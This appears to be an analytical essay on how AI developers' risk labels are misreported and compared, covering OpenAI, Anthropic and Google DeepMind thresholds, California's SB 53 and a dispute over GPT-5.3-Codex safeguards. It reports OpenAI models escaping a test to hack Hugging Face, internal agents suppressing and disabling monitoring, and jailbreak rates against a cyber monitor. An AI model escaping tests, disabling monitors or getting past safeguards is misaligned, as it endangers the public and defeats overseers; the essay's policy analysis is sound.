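Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* lists the areas in OpenAI's framework as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, "harmful persuasion", and AI self-improvement. Neither version of the framework has that list, because OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, in the same revision that made self-improvement its own category.

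A reader who trusted the list would expect a persuasion rating for Astra, and might take its absence as good news. The correct version is shorter:

> It identifies three high-risk capability areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement.

The article gives only the framework's original publication date, December 2023, which may explain why it uses the old category. In October, the same outlet, Help Net Security, avoided the problem in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), which names the April 2025 version as its source and describes Critical as the higher of two cybersecurity thresholds. A list of four OpenAI levels, from low to critical, also suggests that a writer has used the 2023 text.

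### Safeguards reported as a grade

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* covers the October 2024 revision of the policy. According to the article, Anthropic "grades its models" on the ASL scale, and all Claude models were then at ASL-2, "meaning they meet baseline safety standards".

The first claim was a fair description of the 2023 policy, but in the revision that the article reports, Anthropic stopped using ASL as a name for models. The second claim comes close to treating the label as approval, because "meet" makes ASL-2 sound like a test the models had passed, when it was a set of measures Anthropic had to maintain.

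A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn nothing from this about whether the model gives bad medical advice, which Anthropic's policy doesn't cover. The passage could have read:

> Anthropic protects its models with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. All current Claude models are under ASL-2, meaning Anthropic judges them far enough from needing ASL-3.

### Uncertainty reported as a finding

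Sam Altman's post that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity was firmer than his company's evidence. SecurityBrief Asia likewise reported that OpenAI "classifies" the model as High capability. In the system card, OpenAI wrote only that it was "treating" the model as High, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. Altman needed only a few more words:

> This is our first model that we're treating as "high" for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework.

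According to Fortune's account of the launch post, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. This doubt is narrower than the one in the system card, because a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI could therefore have ruled out full automation and the model could still have qualified as High.

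Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, from the outside security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, contains the opposite error. It describes "High" under OpenAI's framework as "a conservative deployment posture". High is a capability threshold, and the conservative posture was OpenAI's decision to treat this model as though it had crossed it. If readers adopted Irregular's definition, they would mistake a later, well-supported finding of High for more caution. A better version would be:

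> Treating a model as "High" before the evidence is conclusive is a conservative deployment posture.

Writers can also turn an open question into a near miss. The summary attached to Constantin's article of 18 August explains that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra "neared a critical cyber threshold". "Neared" puts Astra just below the threshold. OpenAI had written that day that Astra "may meet" it, which left open the possibility that the model was already over. Two weeks later, the company concluded that it was. The summary should have been:

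> OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework after early evidence that Astra might meet a critical cyber threshold.

### "Below the threshold" reported as "safe"

OpenAI's wording comes close to this mistake. In the introduction to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that "they were safe to deploy" in the areas it tracked. It added that its evaluations had "shown" that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity.

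The sentence is defensible because of the words "in the areas tracked". OpenAI was discussing only severe harm, and a model could help a criminal rob a few hundred people without coming near that. If a journalist quotes "safe to deploy" and leaves out the qualification, the claim becomes much bigger than its evidence. "Shown" is also too strong for tests that OpenAI itself treats as a lower bound. A more careful version would be:

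> So far, our tests have found no model capable enough, even without safeguards, to pose severe risks in the areas we track.

A model rated below High may differ little from one treated as High. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity but treated its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. OpenAI's own tests had shown an improvement, but Irregular, an outside tester, found the newer model "materially similar" to the older one. The different labels are therefore weak grounds for calling the first model safe and the second dangerous.

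Google DeepMind's policy treats a model below all of the company's capability levels as posing an acceptable risk. This rule determines what the company may do next under that policy. It isn't evidence about other harms, and it depends on the tests having found what the model can do.

### When shorthand does no harm

Some loose wording is harmless. An online summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 states that Anthropic could not rule out "ASL-3 uplift" for Opus 4 and deployed it under "ASL-3 safeguards". Only the second use fits the policy in force at the time, but the words "uplift" and "safeguards" make the two meanings clear, so a reader is unlikely to draw a wrong conclusion.

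The same is true of much office talk. Suppose an engineer at the company that made Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, calls it "a Level 3 model" to tell a colleague which servers may store its weights. The phrase is enough for the colleague, who only needs to know the security rules. If a salesperson says the same thing to a hospital, the buyer may take it as a safety rating. The phrase is worth correcting if the listener would do something differently after hearing the full version.

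### The biology thresholds side by side

A writer can describe every company's label correctly and still compare the labels badly. The biology thresholds all concern help with weapons, but they differ in who receives the help, what the developer compares it with, and how much harm must follow.

| Threshold | Who or what has the ability | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, helped by the model | None stated | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
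| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background, helped by the model | Tools available in 2021 | Creation of a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN critical capability level | People with low to medium resources, helped by the model | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team, using the model in place of a rare specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
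| OpenAI, Critical | An expert helped by the model, or the model working with equipment and no human intervention | None stated | A highly dangerous new threat; for the model working alone, any regulated or new biological threat |

Suppose Heron helps a chemistry graduate make a known poison gas that might kill 20 people. OpenAI could rate Heron High under the wording of its threshold, because the graduate fits OpenAI's definition of a novice and the gas is a known chemical threat, though OpenAI could object that its framework concerns much larger harms. Anthropic would need to find serious potential for catastrophic damage, and 20 deaths probably wouldn't qualify. Under Google DeepMind's framework, Heron might reach the lower tracked level for significant harm, but not the critical level.

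The result could be the reverse for an attack with radiological material. Google DeepMind's critical level covers radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's current thresholds and OpenAI's High and Critical levels don't.

The baseline can also change how much uplift a model appears to give. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 3% chance with the best AI models of 2023, and a 4% chance with Heron. Heron doubles the chance of success compared with 2021 but raises it by only a third compared with 2023. A developer using the later baseline could honestly report much less uplift from the same experiment.

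Google DeepMind's baseline also differs from OpenAI's, although both exclude today's chatbots. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, which can include new websites or cheaper laboratory equipment that now help beginners. OpenAI's stops at 2021, so its testers would have to exclude these newer tools or risk understating the model's contribution.

Harm is the hardest column to compare. Google says in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm for CBRN scenarios are "highly uncertain" because historical data is lacking. Two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether the likely harm is severe. OpenAI's High threshold avoids part of this problem because it depends on whether a novice can create the threat, but it gives less weight to how bad the attack would be.

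### The cyber thresholds side by side

The gaps are wider in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has no formal threshold.

| Threshold | Who or what has the ability | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes obstacles for attackers, whose skill OpenAI doesn't specify | The bottlenecks that exist now | More attacks of existing kinds, on a larger scale |
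| Google DeepMind, cyber critical capability level | Attackers of any kind, helped by the model | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale, from high-impact attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model with tools and no human intervention, or working from only a broad goal | None stated | Possible catastrophe, for instance through attacks on military or industrial systems |

OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on the resulting harm. A model that automates break-ins at reasonably well-defended companies could meet OpenAI's High threshold, but Google DeepMind might decide that the added harm wasn't severe if the victims could restore their systems within a day.

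A different model might automate very little but help a skilled team with the hardest part of an attack on a power grid. Google DeepMind could find that this model had reached the critical level if its help added enough expected harm. OpenAI's threshold fits this case less naturally, because OpenAI would have to decide whether helping with one difficult attack removes a bottleneck to "scaling" attacks. So neither threshold is just a stricter version of the other.

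Anthropic's empty row means that nobody can say a Claude model is "above" or "below" the company's cyber threshold, as they can with models from the other two companies. Giving Claude a zero in this row of a chart would be making up a result. The empty row doesn't mean that Claude models are poor at hacking or that Anthropic does nothing about misuse.

### Why ASL-3, High and a CCL don't convert

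A buyer's guide might compare three models by their risk labels and rank Gemini 3.1 Pro as the least dangerous, because it is "below the CCL" while Claude Opus 4 is "ASL-3" and GPT-5.3-Codex is "High".

Anthropic's label names safeguards it adopted because of CBRN weapons, and OpenAI's is a precaution about hacking. Google DeepMind's is a negative finding for a model that had passed the cyber alert threshold. All three labels could be correct even if the models were equally useful to an attacker.

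Converting the labels to a common scale wouldn't fix this. Treating ASL-3 as equal to High might be roughly right for a model that helps novices with a known biological weapon. It would fail for a model that is High only in cybersecurity, because Anthropic has no matching threshold. It would also fail for a more dangerous model that Anthropic protects with a stronger version of its ASL-3 safeguards.

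Even two models with the same label from the same company can differ in important ways. OpenAI found that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra meet its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but that threshold is only a minimum. Help Net Security reports that Terra solves about half the tasks on one hard coding benchmark, and that OpenAI still recommends Astra for the most complex coding.

Terra also costs a tenth as much as Astra per token (a chunk of text a model reads or writes), so an attacker with a fixed budget could buy ten times as many tokens. That might make up for Terra's lower ability on tasks where repeated attempts help, although it would also give OpenAI's monitors more chances to notice the attack. Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra, but readers would still need to know how well those protections work at that price and volume.

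### Comparisons that remain fair

The best comparisons use the same test under the same conditions. On CWE-bench v1, which measures how well models fix security flaws, Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives these scores:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 68% |
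| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 55% |

Elsewhere in the article, Argon "seems to be ahead of its closest competition" on this benchmark, which the scores contradict. A correct sentence would be:

> Argon ties with GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 on the CWE-bench v1 benchmark, which evaluates a model's ability to fix security flaws.

Opus 5.5 and Astra can be compared by their scores at fixing flaws, which are one point apart, but not by their labels. OpenAI labels Astra Critical, while Anthropic has no cyber threshold for Opus. Fixing flaws differs from attacking a well-defended system from start to finish, so the scores don't show that Opus would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. A one-point difference is also too small to rank the two models unless we know how many tasks there were.

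Readers should also check which versions a benchmark tested. Google is giving trusted defenders and its own teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. If a benchmark compared that version with a rival whose filters were on, the filters would account for part of the gap in scores. Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex with earlier OpenAI models had a similar weakness, because the models ran in different software.

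A developer can also choose comparisons that favor its model. thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. Suppose Flash scores 60 on one test and 80 on another, Pro scores 75 and 65, and Argon scores 70 on both. Argon scores below each older model on one test. If the developer shows only Flash's first score and Pro's second, Argon appears to have improved on both tests.

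In the same review, thezvi notes that Google's safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds" for Argon. Rewording this as "Argon has reached various thresholds" would remove the uncertainty. A fuller comparison with Astra would have to go area by area, using the same kind of finding in each.

People can also compare what companies disclose, as long as they don't treat disclosure as a measure of danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests that seven developers had reported. For biology and chemistry, it credits Anthropic with more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 at a high level of detail, and Google DeepMind with a moderate level of detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists none for DeepSeek's R1. This is good evidence that Anthropic told the public more, but it doesn't show whether R1 was more or less dangerous than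 Opus 4, because there were no results to compare.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* applies a related test to eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The test is whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from what a model can do, through the threshold and safeguards, to the remaining risk and the decision to release. It works across companies because it doesn't assume that their thresholds are equal. The paper finds weaker documentation where companies publish polished conclusions without disclosing enough about the rule behind a decision or how they elicited the model's abilities.

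Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections for capability assessments, misuse safeguards and independent testing, which should make it easier to compare like with like. But thezvi writes that he often had no way to tell what the report's scores meant.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability, but it would not yet allow fair comparisons between companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. The measure also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

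Perplexity is hard to compare across models partly because it usually depends on how each model divides up text. It is calculated from the model's average "surprise" at each token. Suppose two models each have a total surprise of 200 units on the same page, but one splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their perplexities are e^(200/100), or about 7.4, and e^(200/125), or about 5.0. Lower is better, so the second model looks more capable even though it predicted the page no better. Laboratories could correct for this by averaging over characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a set of texts that none of their models had been trained on.

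## Using company labels in law and policy

A developer that ignores its own risk label can break California's frontier AI law, SB 53, even though the law doesn't mention "High", "ASL-3" or any other company label. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

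The framework must describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds, what protections it applies, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and the protections.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, promises that outside experts will attack the safeguards of any Level 3 model before release. The law didn't require that promise, but once the developer has published it, skipping the tests violates the law. A competitor that never made the promise can legally skip them. Developers therefore have a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. In defence of the law, legislators would have struggled to write a good biology threshold themselves, and Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its policy in under three years.

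A developer can also change its promises. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so customers might use a model for weeks before learning that the rule behind its label has become weaker.

### What each duty in SB 53 refers to

| Duty | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| Follow the published framework | The developer's adherence to its own policy |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | A deployment to people outside the company |
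| Send the state summaries of assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Use inside the company |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Events, most of which involve death or injury |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | The developer's public claims |

None of these duties depends on the state finding that a model is dangerous. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes later training, so if a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. A model trained more efficiently, with half as much computing power, could be more capable, yet the law would not cover it.

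Under the ban on false statements, a developer that tells the public a model is below High when its own tests show otherwise risks a penalty, even if it never promised any particular safeguard. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, which probably protects most loose wording by executives.

California's law also sets a lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the law, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could contribute to 200 deaths might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without being the kind of danger OpenAI designed its High label for.

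The incident rule is narrow, because three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. It is debatable whether this description fits the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED.

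### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own framework allowed it. The ban depended on the residual risk of the deployment. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, so it too now mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it.

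Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and describe the protections each tier would need. They agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. They also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees the reasoning as well as the label. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign.

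The European code refers to capability, protections and residual risk in turn. It still leaves developers to define the risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can question the result.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group made the accusation publicly rather than in a lawsuit because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

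OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. For that level, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". Such safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

The instruction concerns use by OpenAI's own staff, and the question was whether they could use the model on a large scale. The common accusation that OpenAI released the model without required safeguards is therefore slightly wrong. The framework requires protections against misuse before release to customers, and OpenAI had described those protections at length.

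The two sides barely disagreed about the facts. In the system card, OpenAI described a monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex through its standard software. The system reviewed the model's actions only after they happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring didn't prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use. In its defence, OpenAI argued that it didn't need such a report.

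OpenAI reads the instruction as applying only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without human direction. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

The framework offers some support for this. The column beside the instruction explains that a misaligned model would be dangerous because it could have long-range autonomy and bypass OpenAI's controls. If the safeguards exist to deal with that danger, requiring them only when it is present makes some sense.

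The Midas Project reads the instruction to mean that High cyber capability is enough, because it contains no other condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed that the documents didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the launch.

Another part of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. In a separate table, OpenAI says it may require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked area. On OpenAI's reading, the cyber instruction adds little to this. OpenAI could reply that the table lists only "potential" responses, while the cyber instruction is firm.

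The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that can show a model is safe from misalignment. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI could still have cited GPT-5.3-Codex's limited autonomy, but it would have had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, with evidence, for its Safety Advisory Group to judge. OpenAI's reading instead treats limited autonomy as a reason not to write the report. The company may have intended that reading, but the stricter one fits the framework's wording better.

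### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI told Fortune that the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the ability, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

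Some evidence in the system card supports the same conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither finding meets OpenAI's definition, which requires the model to manage a whole attack and to trick people when necessary.

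OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking the autonomy capability because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have had trouble avoiding the safeguards on either reading.

### What has happened since

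In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project renewed its criticism after the break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy because they had worked independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*).

The models in that incident were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor, so their behaviour doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it weakens OpenAI's defence for later models. Under both readings, if a model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy, OpenAI must have the misalignment safeguards in place before using it internally on a large scale.

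Experts also disputed whether those models had reached Critical, which would have triggered a halt to development. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought they had, but he acknowledged that the Critical threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that it wasn't clear the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Such vague wording is harmless in a voluntary policy that nobody enforces, but under SB 53 a penalty could depend on it.

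In the same article, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment "rather than a legal requirement". By July 2026 that was only partly right, because OpenAI could choose what to promise in its safety framework but California law required it to keep those promises.

The state then began its own inquiry into the break-in. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. On 16 November he sued the company.

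Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of public nuisance and of violating its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Neither report mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The February accusation has led to no reported ruling or penalty, so the meaning of the disputed instruction remains unsettled. OpenAI hadn't published its promised clarification by 1 December.

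The lawsuit shows another way a voluntary policy can gain legal force. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, and a state can make that argument under ordinary consumer law. The penalty per violation is much smaller than under SB 53, but 400 violations would reach $1 million, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts them. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

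### Rules that refer to capability

A law that enforces company frameworks leaves companies to decide what matters. Legislators who want to decide for themselves have to choose what their rule refers to. They might write:

> Nobody may publish the weights of a model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

This rule refers to capability, which has the major advantage of staying with the weights, whether a thief copies them or the developer publishes them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A rule about safeguards has little to apply to when the safeguards can't follow the model.

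In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive listed five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). One is "speed limits" meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. These limits concern how fast AI develops as well as what a single model can do, so they would matter even if nobody planned to release a model.

The main difficulty with a capability rule is proving the capability. The trial with 153 novices left it unclear whether AI doubled their odds of success or did nothing, and a court would do no better with the same data. A capability rule also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. If finding that Heron can help a novice brings a ban on publishing its weights, its developer may prefer three days of testing to three months. Legislators could require a minimum testing effort or let outsiders do the tests. Otherwise, they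 may end up using computing power as a substitute for capability, as California did. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

### Rules that refer to protections

An inspector can more easily check a rule like this:

> A developer must monitor every training run in which a model can use tools, and keep logs that the model cannot alter.

Checking whether the logs exist doesn't require agreement on how dangerous the model is. A rule requiring logs can also apply before release, which matters because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing.

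Both sides of the California lawsuit have supported this approach. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go beyond reporting and require monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Three months later, Bonta asked a court to make OpenAI use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. They disagree about what OpenAI should have done in July, but they want broadly similar rules. Two of Amodei's other principles (testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies) would help outsiders check whether such rules were working.

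An inspector may find a safeguard in place and still learn little about how well it works. GPT-5.3-Codex had a monitor that blocked dangerous cyber requests. Attackers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against it and found six complete ones, or about one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

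Someone using a checklist would have recorded that the monitor was installed and running. OpenAI had other layers of defence, including account bans, and judged that the jailbreaks from its own campaign didn't have to delay the launch. That decision may have been reasonable, but it required the kind of judgement about risk that the checklist was supposed to avoid. The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

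Legislators could instead specify the result a safeguard must achieve, such as stopping a given share of attacks by testers of a given skill. Regulators would have to update the test often. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid, and a legislature usually moves more slowly than a company.

### Rules that refer to residual risk

New York's abandoned ban shows what a rule of this kind might look like:

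> Nobody may deploy a model if the deployment creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

A rule about residual risk is closest to what the public wants from a law. It lets Heron's developer give vetted vaccine researchers a less filtered version while withholding it from everyone else. It also allows for defences outside the company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders comparing AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous when companies fix them quickly, and only a rule about residual risk can fully account for that.

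In June, Anthropic proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous AI deployments, with fines tied to global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It has also long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercial models. A large company would find it harder to treat a revenue-based fine as a cost of doing business than SB 53's $1 million fine, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger companies.

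Nobody can measure the risk with much confidence. In Section 1's made-up example, if one user in a million is dangerous, an average of 0.1 dangerous users get past the safeguards on Heron's public version. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the average is 1. A regulator and a developer could both be honest and agree about the model and its filters, but still reach risk estimates that differ tenfold, because neither can observe what share of users are dangerous.

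They would also have to agree on what the model adds to existing dangers. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a textbook counts as an existing source but a competitor's chatbot doesn't. This is stricter than the company clauses that take account of rivals' models. If legislators don't specify the comparison, companies may choose the more convenient one.

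A rule limited to deployment would miss the cases that have caused the most trouble in California. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Neither the large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex nor the test from which OpenAI's models escaped was deployment in this sense. A residual-risk rule therefore has to explicitly cover training, testing and internal use.

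### Writing a rule without borrowing a label

Rules based on capability, safeguards and residual risk work better together than separately. Capability is a sensible trigger for stricter duties, and inspectors can check safeguards. An authority that can stop a release needs to consider residual risk, because a list of safeguards doesn't show whether they are enough. The European code comes fairly close to this arrangement, although developers still set the tiers.

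Under any of these approaches, it is a mistake to write a company's label into the rule. Suppose a hospital network puts this in its contracts:

> The supplier's model must not be rated High, ASL-3 or above.

The hospital wants to avoid dangerous models. But ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, so the clause could reject a model because its developer protects it well. It would accept a model from a developer that has no labels. The supplier could also bring a product within the clause by changing its framework, without changing the model.

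The hospital could ask for the facts instead:

> The supplier must state whether it has found, or cannot rule out, that the model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon or automate attacks on well-defended computer systems. It must name the tests and framework version it relied on and list the safeguards active in the product supplied. It must notify the buyer within ten days if any of this changes.
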